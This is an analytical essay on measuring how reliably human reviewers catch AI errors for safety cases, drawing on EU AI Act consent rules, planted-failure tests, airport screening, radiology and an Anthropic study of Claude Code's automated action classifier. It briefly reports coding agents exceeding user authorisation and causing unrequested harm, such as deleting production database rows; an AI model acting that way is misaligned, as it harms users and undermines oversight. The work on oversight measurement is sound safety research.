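European law largely prevents developers of high-risk AI systems from measuring their reviewers before launch without telling them. Article 60 of the AI Act covers tests in real-world conditions before a system goes on the market or into service, and Article 61 sets out the consent they require. Both have applied since 2 August 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text. Article 60 covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and, since an amendment in July 2026, products such as medical devices. Countries may also allow tests of AI in cars and aircraft under a new Article 60a, with the same consent rule.

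The Article 14 duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight applies later, from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. Developers can therefore already run tests that might support a claim about oversight, under rules that affect what those tests can measure.

Participants must consent before the test begins. The provider must tell them the test's nature and objectives, how long they will take part, and that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. This seems to include reviewers, since it is hard to describe someone whose work supplies the test's results as anything other than a participant. A provider could argue that the rule protects only the people the AI makes decisions about, because participants must also be told how to have the AI's decisions reversed.

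Each of these protections makes the measurements less reliable. Reviewers who know the objectives can guess what the provider hopes to find, and the right to refuse lets the least careful reviewers decline to take part. Article 60 also requires qualified people to oversee the test and lets authorities inspect it unannounced, so reviewers may work under closer supervision than they will after launch. A test can last up to six months, or twelve with an extension, which may be too short for complacency to develop fully.

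The Act allows a provider to test without consent only in law enforcement, and only if seeking consent would prevent the test, the test does not harm the subjects, and the provider deletes their personal data afterwards. In other fields, lawful evidence from before launch will usually come from people who know they are being observed.

After launch, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, partly to check that it still meets requirements such as human oversight. Article 72 has no consent procedure like the one in Article 61, although data protection law still applies. The best unobtrusive evidence therefore arrives after the decision to launch. A developer could start with a small deployment and expand it only if the records support the rate estimated in the trial.

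### Research ethics and the monitoring of workers

Studies of systems already on the market fall outside Article 60, but other rules apply. In the United States, the federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, let an ethics board waive consent only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, researchers must also show that they could not practicably use anonymous data. Where appropriate, they must inform participants afterwards.

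Researchers who want to measure ordinary supervision have a good case that seeking consent is impracticable, because asking could change the behaviour they want to measure. It is harder to show that the risk is minimal. Reviewers could lose their jobs over a list of the errors each of them missed, so researchers would need to keep it from the employer. The Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded research, and a company that checks its own quality is often not doing research as the rule defines it. Such a company may face fewer formal obstacles than a university, although the risk to its staff is just as great.

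Consent is a doubtful legal basis for recording employees under European data protection law, because few feel free to refuse their employer. Employers therefore usually rely on another basis, such as a legitimate interest in checking quality, and must normally tell staff what they record and why. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights treated advance notice as an important factor in judging whether an employer's monitoring was lawful. National law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor employees.

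A company that wants to test a high-risk system on its own staff faces a difficulty, because the AI Act requires freely given consent and data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give it. An outside research team that never tells managers who refused would make the consent more credible.

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place and lets countries protect workers more strongly. It also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as a high-risk use, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. A company that used AI to score how attentively its reviewers work could therefore have a second high-risk system to oversee.

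A company can tell staff about permanent logging without spoiling the evidence. If the logging continues after launch, staff will still know about it then, as the German nurses did with their logged dispensers. The problem arises when a company adds extra logging for a trial and announces it as part of the study.

### Measuring with less awareness

Researchers can ask for consent well in advance without saying which days or cases they will measure, as the American hospital that filmed its colonoscopists did. The AI Act allows this to some extent, since Article 61 does not require providers to identify the cases they will measure. The Act probably does not permit general consent to any future study, because it defines consent as willingness to take part in a particular test.

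Delayed disclosure goes further, with researchers measuring first, explaining afterwards and letting people withdraw their data. Almog's freelancers, for example, did not know they were in an experiment. An ethics board might approve something similar for reviewers, but Article 61 rules it out for tests before launch because consent has to come first. As the cockpit audits show, there is also a practical risk that reviewers who discover their employer has secretly studied them may distrust every later measurement, including the ordinary logs.

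Using routine records avoids much of the observation effect. Paskov and colleagues list natural experiments and phased rollouts among the remedies experts proposed for problems with AI trials. A company could introduce a new review tool one office at a time, in random order, and compare offices using records it already keeps. Reviewers would know about the tool but would not be reacting to a study.

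Researchers can also use records to estimate how much a trial changed behaviour. When they recruit reviewers, they can ask for permission to use logs from the preceding months. These logs show how the same people worked before anyone approached them, so the request for consent can't have influenced the recorded behaviour. If the reviewers opened 60% of source documents in the three months before the trial and 90% during it, and the cases and workload were similar, the trial probably made them more diligent.

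This comparison needs a system that is already in use, such as an earlier version of the one on trial, and it leaves out anyone who refuses permission. It also measures reviewers' effort more easily than how well they catch errors, because the old logs record which documents they opened but not how many of the outputs they approved were wrong.

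## Known failures planted in the work

The faulty scores in Allegheny County gave researchers a set of AI errors they could count, which logs rarely contain. A company can create such a set by planting failures. If it plants 200 errors and reviewers catch 150, the detection rate for those errors is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. The company can calculate this rate without rechecking the approved outputs or estimating how often the AI is wrong.

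Reviewers may catch the AI's own failures at a different rate from the 75% for planted errors, either because planted errors are easier or harder to spot or because reviewers work differently when they suspect a test. Planted errors also can't be used to measure false alarms, so a company should plant some outputs it knows are correct too.

### What people know about the test

How much a test changes behaviour depends partly on what people have been told.

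| What people know | Example | What the detection rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| A test is under way, and what it tests | Radiologists reading test mammograms in a laboratory | What people catch when they are looking for it |
| Someone is studying them, but not for what | Paid testers using a coding agent | Observed work, with effort directed at whatever seems to matter |
| Tests sometimes occur, but not when | Airport screeners | Ordinary work in a place that runs such tests |

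If a company will keep running surprise tests after launch, the last row matches its deployed conditions, and the measured rate needs no correction for observation. If it will stop, even occasional tests may have made reviewers more alert during the trial than they will be after launch. Reviewers can also work out more about the trial than they were told.

### The Claude Code experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Users go back to approving actions themselves after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

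To test whether this was at least as safe as human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage.

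The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the disagreements, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If their misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The commands the check missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, so a safety case should not multiply the two miss rates.

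The check's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same people as they tire. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue is still plausible, since CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes airport data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes of heavy workload.

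### Records from ordinary users

Anthropic also examined how people use Claude Code outside the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they want something else.

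Many commands run without a person reviewing them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Human approval therefore covers less in practice than it did in the experiment, where every tester saw the dangerous prompt.

To look for actual harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

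These users were not in an experiment, so the comparison avoids the testers' reaction to being evaluated. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 harmful flagged sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, which would reverse the result.

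### Two possible biases in the experiment

Being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. If so, ordinary users catch fewer than 13.6% of dangerous commands, which strengthens the case for changing the default.

The test environment may instead have made testers less vigilant. They had no projects of their own to lose, and some may have realized that a dangerous command could do no damage there. Because they were hired for a coding study, they also had reason to concentrate on the code. If they were less vigilant, users protecting their own work would catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, and the experiment exaggerates the benefit of the automated check.

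The table shows how much either bias would matter, assuming that the check always catches 89%.

| Assumption | Human detection rate in ordinary use | Human misses per 1,000 | Check's misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation doubled the testers' rate | 6.8% | 932 | 110 |
| The biases cancel out | 13.6% | 864 | 110 |
| The test environment halved their rate | 27.2% | 728 | 110 |
| The test environment cut it to a fifth | 68.0% | 320 | 110 |
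| An unusually careful user | 95.0% | 50 | 110 |

Ordinary users would have to catch about 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The largest ratio in the hand hygiene studies was 2.8, and a bias of that size would raise the human rate to only 38%. The check is therefore probably better than the average user, whichever bias was stronger. The 13.6% figure itself is much less certain, and a safety case that relies on the human detection rate would need evidence beyond this experiment.

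The average also hides the result for the careful user in the last row. Anthropic concedes in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The post also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The sample is small and the software has changed since, but real failures may well be harder to recognise than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

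Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment cannot show how well users would review such changes, because the testers had nothing at stake.

The developer, Anthropic, also ran the study. It sells Claude Code and says that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. Others can check the arithmetic from the published counts, but not the choice of commands. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of constant confirmations but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

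### Programmers who knew they were being recorded

The recording was hard to forget in a much smaller study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), because each of the 36 programmers wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded physiological signals. They each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In every round of three, one solution was correct, one failed the automatic tests, and one passed them despite a "silent" defect, such as ignoring refunds in a customer's bill. The instructions included a warning that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

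Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Being recorded clearly did not make them vigilant enough, but without an unrecorded group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped. One participant explained that the tasks "felt low stakes", a concern that also applies to Anthropic's testers.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. One participant who had failed a task without realising it began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The table shows what happened afterwards.

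| Tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Corrected it | 28% | 51% |

In the second round, people interpreted what they found better and possibly chose better checks, but they did not check more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, and some may come from participants having learned what the study was testing. A trial that gives reviewers their results halfway through should therefore report the two halves separately.

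The choice of defects mattered as much as the feedback. Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another task. Anyone who plants errors could raise or lower the detection rate by choosing different ones, so a safety case should explain how the planted errors compare with those the AI actually makes.

### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have planted failures in live work for decades. American officials introduced threat image projection partly to make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was real. If it wasn't, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

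*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it monitored them.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests at X-ray positions, a lower rate than for the projected images. But screeners who scored higher on projected images tended to do better on covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by almost half for each standard deviation in score. Scores on projected images can therefore help to compare screeners, but Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

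Scoring individual reviewers takes many planted failures. Buser and colleagues estimate that an airport needs about 100 projected images per screener for a rough comparison, and on average more than 200 if the score has consequences for the person. A person who reviews 50 AI outputs a day, 3% of them planted, would need about seven months of working days to see 214 planted failures. A company can measure a whole team's average much sooner.

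Screeners' hit rate rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small part of its library each year. Reviewers could likewise learn to recognise planted errors that they see repeatedly.

### Recognisable tests

A reviewer who can tell that a failure was planted may catch it without the skill needed to catch a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected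 onto bags.

The effect on the measured miss rate was surprisingly small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on the same images. They estimate that without threats lying at odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects made no detectable difference. Screeners can apparently notice that an image looks odd without relying on that to find the threat.

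Recognising the tester may matter more. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration had a contractor repeat its covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had run them. *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that screeners did worse against the contractor. Officials at smaller airports had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

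The TSA later had local and headquarters teams run the same scenarios. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) reports that in each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners again caught fewer items when the testers came from headquarters. At one airport, the auditors saw the local official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told them that staff often knew about a test because the team always used the same bag. For checked luggage, the two teams' results agreed closely enough to meet the TSA's standard, perhaps because those screeners don't meet the person with the bag.

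This is some of the best evidence that suspecting a test raises detection in real work. It isn't conclusive, because about 80 local teams built their own test bags and some bags may have been easier. The size of the gap is also classified. A company that plants errors in AI outputs could make similar mistakes by always inserting them on a Monday, or by using invented patients with no earlier records.

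### Whole systems and individual reviewers

The European screeners' 79% contrasts with the results of covert American tests in 2015, in which agents got past security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report cited by Security Magazine. Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source as saying that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The American agents were trying to beat the system, so their results cannot show that American screeners were worse than European ones at an ordinary search.

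In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Inspector General responsible for the 2015 tests blamed the failures on technology and procedures as well as human error. An operator cannot catch a weapon that the scanner does not show. Similarly, if a review tool cuts off a long AI output before the planted error, the miss should count in an estimate of whether the whole process stops failures, but not in an estimate of how carefully people read.

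### Failure frequency

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to dismiss ambiguous signs.

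Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months they inserted 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into an American hospital's ordinary screening. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory.

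| | Ordinary work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. A hospital that relied on the laboratory result would expect to miss 120 cancers per 1,000, but readers in ordinary work missed closer to 300. Neither rate applies to cancers in general, because radiologists had originally read some of the mammograms as normal.

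Evans and colleagues admit that the setting changed along with the frequency of cancer. The laboratory readers knew they were in a test, so observation could explain part of the improvement. They think motivation is an unlikely cause, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients. The researchers could not separate the effects of setting and frequency by adding more cancer cases at the hospital, because radiologists would have noticed at once. In Gur's study, radiologists did better overall in the clinic than in the laboratory, but that comparison counted false alarms as well as missed cancers.

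Planting failures makes them more frequent, which can change the detection rate. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in the second experiment their false alarms almost tripled. Airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert. If a company plants errors in 3% of outputs during a trial and none afterwards, its reviewers will probably catch fewer real failures than the trial suggests. It should either keep planting at the same rate or plant so few that reviewers hardly notice the difference. Planting so few requires a large trial, since 100 planted failures at one per 1,000 outputs would take 100,000 outputs.

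The studies of coding agents differed widely in how often they planted failures. Two-thirds of the programmers' tasks began with faulty code, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Even the programmers quickly relaxed. They corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

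When auto mode returns control to users after repeated blocks, a larger share of the commands they see may be dangerous, so they might catch more than Anthropic's testers did. The experiment did not measure this.

### Harm from planted errors

A planted failure must not take effect if nobody catches it. Anthropic changed only the wording of the prompt, and projected weapons exist only on the screen. Evans and colleagues invented names and patient numbers and kept the cases out of official reports. Planting a wrong dose in a real patient's letter would be much more dangerous, because the patient could receive that dose if the software failed to withdraw the letter. Using an invented patient reduces that risk but makes the planted case easier to recognise.

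Catching a planted failure can also cause trouble, because a reviewer might shut down a system or call in engineers over it. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, the agency told local police about covert tests on the morning they began, for safety, but told local managers only after testing had started. A company could similarly give one person outside the review team the list of planted errors and the power to call off the response.

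Frequent tests may also make people less suspicious of real failures. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. A person reviewing an AI's work could likewise learn to treat a strange output as either a test or a harmless quirk. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests with real items so that screeners continue to expect that a threat may be real.

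Poor results on planted tests can have consequences for reviewers. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores on projected images fall too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. This gives screeners a reason to learn to recognise the test images.

### Debriefing

Telling people about planted failures is fair to them and can improve their work, but it changes any later measurement. Airport screeners find out immediately, and the airport in Buser's study discussed each covert test with the staff involved. Such feedback suits a permanent programme, where it is part of the job. In a short trial, reviewers may tell colleagues about the planted failures, so researchers should wait until the last reviewer has finished, unless the delay would leave someone acting on false information.

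Partial disclosure can leave participants unequally informed about the tests. Evans and colleagues told only the radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report that the case was planted, so those who missed the cancer did not learn that they had been tested. In a longer trial, the most careful reviewers would learn the most about the tests.

Debriefing also lets researchers ask whether reviewers suspected that errors had been planted. They should ask before revealing which items were planted, since people may later believe that they suspected all along. If reviewers who suspected a test caught 90% of the errors and the others caught 70%, suspicion may have made them more careful, or careful reviewers may simply notice more errors and more tests. Randomly varying how realistic the same planted errors look would help separate these explanations.

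## Discounting observed results in a safety case

Suppose reviewers in a trial catch 180 of 200 planted failures, knowing that researchers are counting. A developer who wants to use this 90% catch rate in a safety case has to decide how much of it will last after launch. There seems to be no standard way to do this. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) knew of no standard guidelines for AI developers even on the broader question of how to assess confidence in a safety case.

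The procedure below is a proposal, although most of its parts come from established practice. Medical statisticians adjust flawed studies for bias, and nuclear engineers have compared operators in simulators with operators in real plants. The American regulator of medical devices asks for tests realistic enough to predict ordinary use, and specialists in safety cases have methods for handling the doubts that remain. Together these suggest seven steps:

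1. State the highest miss rate in deployment that the safety case can accept.
2. List the ways in which the trial differs from deployment.
3. Decide whether each difference probably raised the measured detection rate, lowered it, or could have done either.
4. Redesign the trial to remove as many of these differences as possible.
5. Measure the remaining observation effect locally, by comparing observed and unobserved reviewers who do the same work.
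6. Adjust the measured rate and convert it into a number of missed failures.
7. Keep measuring unobtrusively after launch, and make this a condition of the claim.

### A claim precise enough to test

The required miss rate should come from the rest of the safety case. If an AI system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and the company can accept 200 of them getting past reviewers, the miss rate can be at most 20%. The developer should set this figure before the trial, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the result meets.

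The claim itself should also include the figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby advise that if a case is meant to establish a probability, the argument should state it and justify it explicitly. "Reviewers will miss at most 20% of dangerous errors in deployment" is therefore a better claim than "human oversight is effective".

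For the second step, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, offer a useful way to sort the differences. They define the target question, then imagine an ideal version of the study, with the same aims but no flaws in its execution. *Internal biases* are differences between the real study and the ideal one, while *external biases* are differences between the ideal study and the target question.

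In an oversight trial, losing the results of reviewers who dropped out would be an internal bias. The observation effect on a detection rate is mainly an external bias, and better execution can't remove it, because even a flawless trial would measure how people work when they know they are being studied. Turner and colleagues wrote their checklists for studies that compare treatments, and note that studies estimating a single quantity, such as how common a disease is, would need different ones. A checklist for detection rates would have to cover what reviewers knew about the study, who could see their results and what they thought the sponsor wanted.

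### Deciding which way each difference pushes

Nuclear researchers have found that a test environment can make people either more or less careful. In *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, Shirley and Smidts describe "hypervigilance", in which operators take extra care because they are being watched or expect an accident, and "cavalier behavior", in which operators take less care because nothing real can go wrong.

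Shirley and Smidts cite a study of simulated anaesthesia in which the anaesthetist expected something to go wrong in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. They tried to measure such biases with 30 student operators, but they present the experiment as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence about experienced staff. They add that the tool American regulators use to collect simulator data does not account for these biases.

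The table gives plausible signs for an oversight trial. A particular workplace may differ.

| How the trial differs from deployment | Probable effect on the measured detection rate | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers know that researchers are counting misses | Raises it | Discount |
| Failures are more frequent than at work | Raises it | Discount |
| The trial ends before complacency sets in | Raises it | Discount |
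| A missed failure harms nobody | Lowers it | Bound |
| Reviewers think the sponsor wants quick approvals | Lowers it | Bound |
| Only volunteers take part | Could do either | Widen the range |
| Planted failures stand in for the AI's own | Could do either | Widen the range |

If every important difference between the trial and deployment lowered detection in the trial, the measured rate is a lower bound on detection in deployment, and the developer can use the 90% as it stands but should not raise it. If a difference raised detection, the developer has to discount the result. If the direction is unknown, the developer should widen the range in both directions, and the safety claim has to hold at the lower end.

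How to discount a result depends on the claim as well as the bias. Extra care by reviewers makes it easier to show that people catch enough failures, but harder to show that an automated check catches more than people do. Anthropic made the second kind of claim from its test of Claude Code, although the testers had little at stake, which may have biased the result in the claim's favor.

A developer may want to argue that one bias cancels another, for example that low stakes made up for the effect of being watched. This argument is unsupported unless both effects have been measured. A cautious developer discounts the results fully for the differences that raised detection and makes no upward adjustment for those that lowered it.

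Giving a doubtful trial less weight does not correct its estimate either. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry-based studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Such weights reduce a study's influence on an average, but if the safety case relies on one trial, the result remains 90% whatever the trial's weight.

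### Removing differences by design

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, deals with artificial test conditions mainly by asking manufacturers to make them less artificial. Its 2016 guidance on testing how people use devices warns that participants in early tests "could be unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". The final test therefore has stricter rules:

- Conditions should include the distractions, alarms and poor lighting that users will face.
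- Participants should not think aloud, because people do not do so in ordinary use.
- Some time should pass between training and the test, so that participants forget as much as real users would.
- The manufacturer's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases.
- If a simulation cannot show how people will use the device, the manufacturer should test it in actual use.

(The agency issued a new edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026.)

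An oversight trial could adopt most of these rules. Reviewers would have their normal caseload and interruptions, and researchers would save their questions for the end. Shirley and Smidts suggest occupying participants with another realistic task, such as having a nuclear operator do routine maintenance. They also recommend that any incentive reward honest effort rather than a perfect score, since rewarding results can make participants extra vigilant again.

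The FDA's guidance gives no numerical correction, and the tests it recommends are too small to provide one. The FDA generally asks for at least 15 participants from each user group, which may be enough to expose a badly designed control. But if none of 15 people makes a particular error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). A developer who uses the FDA's test conditions in an oversight trial will need many more observations to support a claimed miss rate.

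### A local comparison

Some difference between the trial and ordinary work usually remains after redesign, and the best way to estimate its effect is to compare the two in the same place. American nuclear researchers attempted this in the early 1980s. To decide which emergency actions to automate and which to leave to control-room operators, designers needed to know how quickly operators respond. Real emergencies were too rare to provide the answer, so the researchers relied on training simulators. In an early description of the programme, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, identified the main problem as verifying that simulator results apply to real accidents, and suggested that plant records might contain enough data for a "calibration".

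Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* (1983) presented the first comparisons between simulators and real events, using the time operators took to make their first correct manual response. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) summarises the results. Experienced operators of boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in real events. Less experienced operators of pressurised-water reactors seemed to take at least as long in the simulator as in the field, but the times were more similar when the researchers obtained records from the plant that the simulator copied.

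A ratio from one group of operators would therefore have been badly wrong for the other. Even within one type of reactor, the comparison depended on which plant supplied the records. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but not conclusive. Staff often filled in plant logs after the event and rounded times to the nearest minute. The ratio also reflects more than the effect of observation, since operators in training have good reason to expect an emergency.

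A later nuclear study, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), tested methods of predicting human error by comparing their predictions with the behaviour of real crews in simulated emergencies in Norway. Because the comparison was with behaviour in a simulator, a method could do well in the study and still be wrong about a real plant.

AI reviewers are easier to study because they handle many cases a day in their ordinary work. Suppose a company randomly enrols half of its reviewers in a trial and plants the same failures in everyone's work. The reviewers in the trial catch 180 of 200 failures and the others catch 160 of 200, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.0, so the estimate is rough even with 400 planted failures.

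If the comparison covers the system that the company wants to launch, the ratio is unnecessary, because the 160 out of 200 already estimates how reviewers work outside the trial. The ratio is useful when the comparison covers an earlier version and only the trial covers the new one. Using it then assumes that observation affects reviewers of both versions equally. That assumption could be wrong, but it is much more plausible than assuming that a ratio from hospital hand hygiene applies to code review.

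### From an odds ratio to missed failures

Let *o* be the odds of a catch in the trial, and let *R* be the factor by which the trial conditions multiplied those odds. Then

deployed odds = *o* / *R*

deployed miss rate = *R* / (*R* + *o*)

*R* is above 1 if reviewers did better in the trial than they will at work, and below 1 if they did worse. With 180 catches and 20 misses, *o* is 9.

The trial's sample adds another uncertainty. If reviewers catch 180 of 200 failures, the one-sided lower 95% confidence bound for their detection rate in the trial is about 86%. The bound is one-sided because only a lower rate threatens the claim. At 86%, *o* is about 6.1. The table uses both 90% and 86% as starting points.

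| *R* | Miss rate, starting from 90% caught | Misses per 1,000 | Miss rate, starting from 86% caught | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 10% | 100 | 14% | 140 |
| 1.21 | 12% | 119 | 16% | 165 |
| 2 | 18% | 182 | 25% | 246 |
| 4 | 31% | 308 | 39% | 394 |

The value 1.21 is the pooled ratio for observed people from McCambridge and colleagues, treated as an odds ratio. The values 2 and 4 are illustrations. An *R* of 2 lowers the detection rate by only about eight points but nearly doubles the misses.

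Working in odds keeps every answer between 0% and 100%, but *R* can still vary between kinds of error, since observation can affect some much more than others.

### The break-even ratio

A developer can also work backwards and ask how large *R* would have to be for the claim to fail. If *m* is the highest acceptable miss rate, the break-even ratio is

*R*\* = *o* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

With 180 catches out of 200 and an acceptable miss rate of 20%, the claim fails if the trial conditions multiplied the odds of a catch by more than 9 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.25. With the lower bound of 86% as the catch rate, the limit is about 1.5.

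Calculating this figure requires only the trial result and the acceptable miss rate, not an estimate of *R*. An optimist who thinks *R* is 1.2 and a sceptic who thinks it is 3 can agree that the threshold is 2.25, then look for evidence about whether *R* is above or below it. Two people who put *R* at 1.2 and 1.8 don't need to settle their disagreement, because the central estimate passes at both values.

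The threshold also does not depend on using odds. Here, an odds ratio of 2.25 is equivalent to a ten-percentage-point fall in the detection rate or a doubling of the miss rate. Someone who finds odds ratios hard to judge can instead ask whether reviewers might miss twice as many failures when nobody is studying them.

Earlier measurements of observation effects should not be used as the correction, but they can show whether a threshold is demanding. The adjusted odds ratio for the observed colonoscopists in Montreal was 1.51. With an effect of that size, the claim would still hold at the central estimate but would have almost no margin at the lower bound. Hagel's hand hygiene figures give an odds ratio of about 4.7, and with an effect that large the claim would fail at both.

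Planting more failures reduces only the sampling error. If reviewers caught 900 of 1,000, the lower bound would rise to about 88% and its break-even ratio to about 1.9. The ratio could not exceed 2.25 unless reviewers caught a larger share, however many failures the company planted. Reviewers would have to catch about 94% to withstand an *R* of 4.

The calculation should cover each important type of failure separately, because an average can hide a weak result. Suppose the 200 planted failures are 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 98, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 82. The break-even ratio is about 12 for the obvious errors but only 1.1 for the subtle ones. If subtle errors cause most of the harm, the overall figure of 2.25 is much too reassuring.

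### Using a range of judgements

If a company can't run a local comparison and the break-even ratio falls within the plausible range, it has to rely on judgement. In the method used by Turner and colleagues, several assessors read the studies and discuss the possible sources of bias. Each assessor then independently marks a range for the size of each bias, chosen so that the truth is twice as likely to lie inside it as outside (a 67% range). Turner and colleagues prefer this to a 95% range because people judge intervals better when the required certainty is lower.

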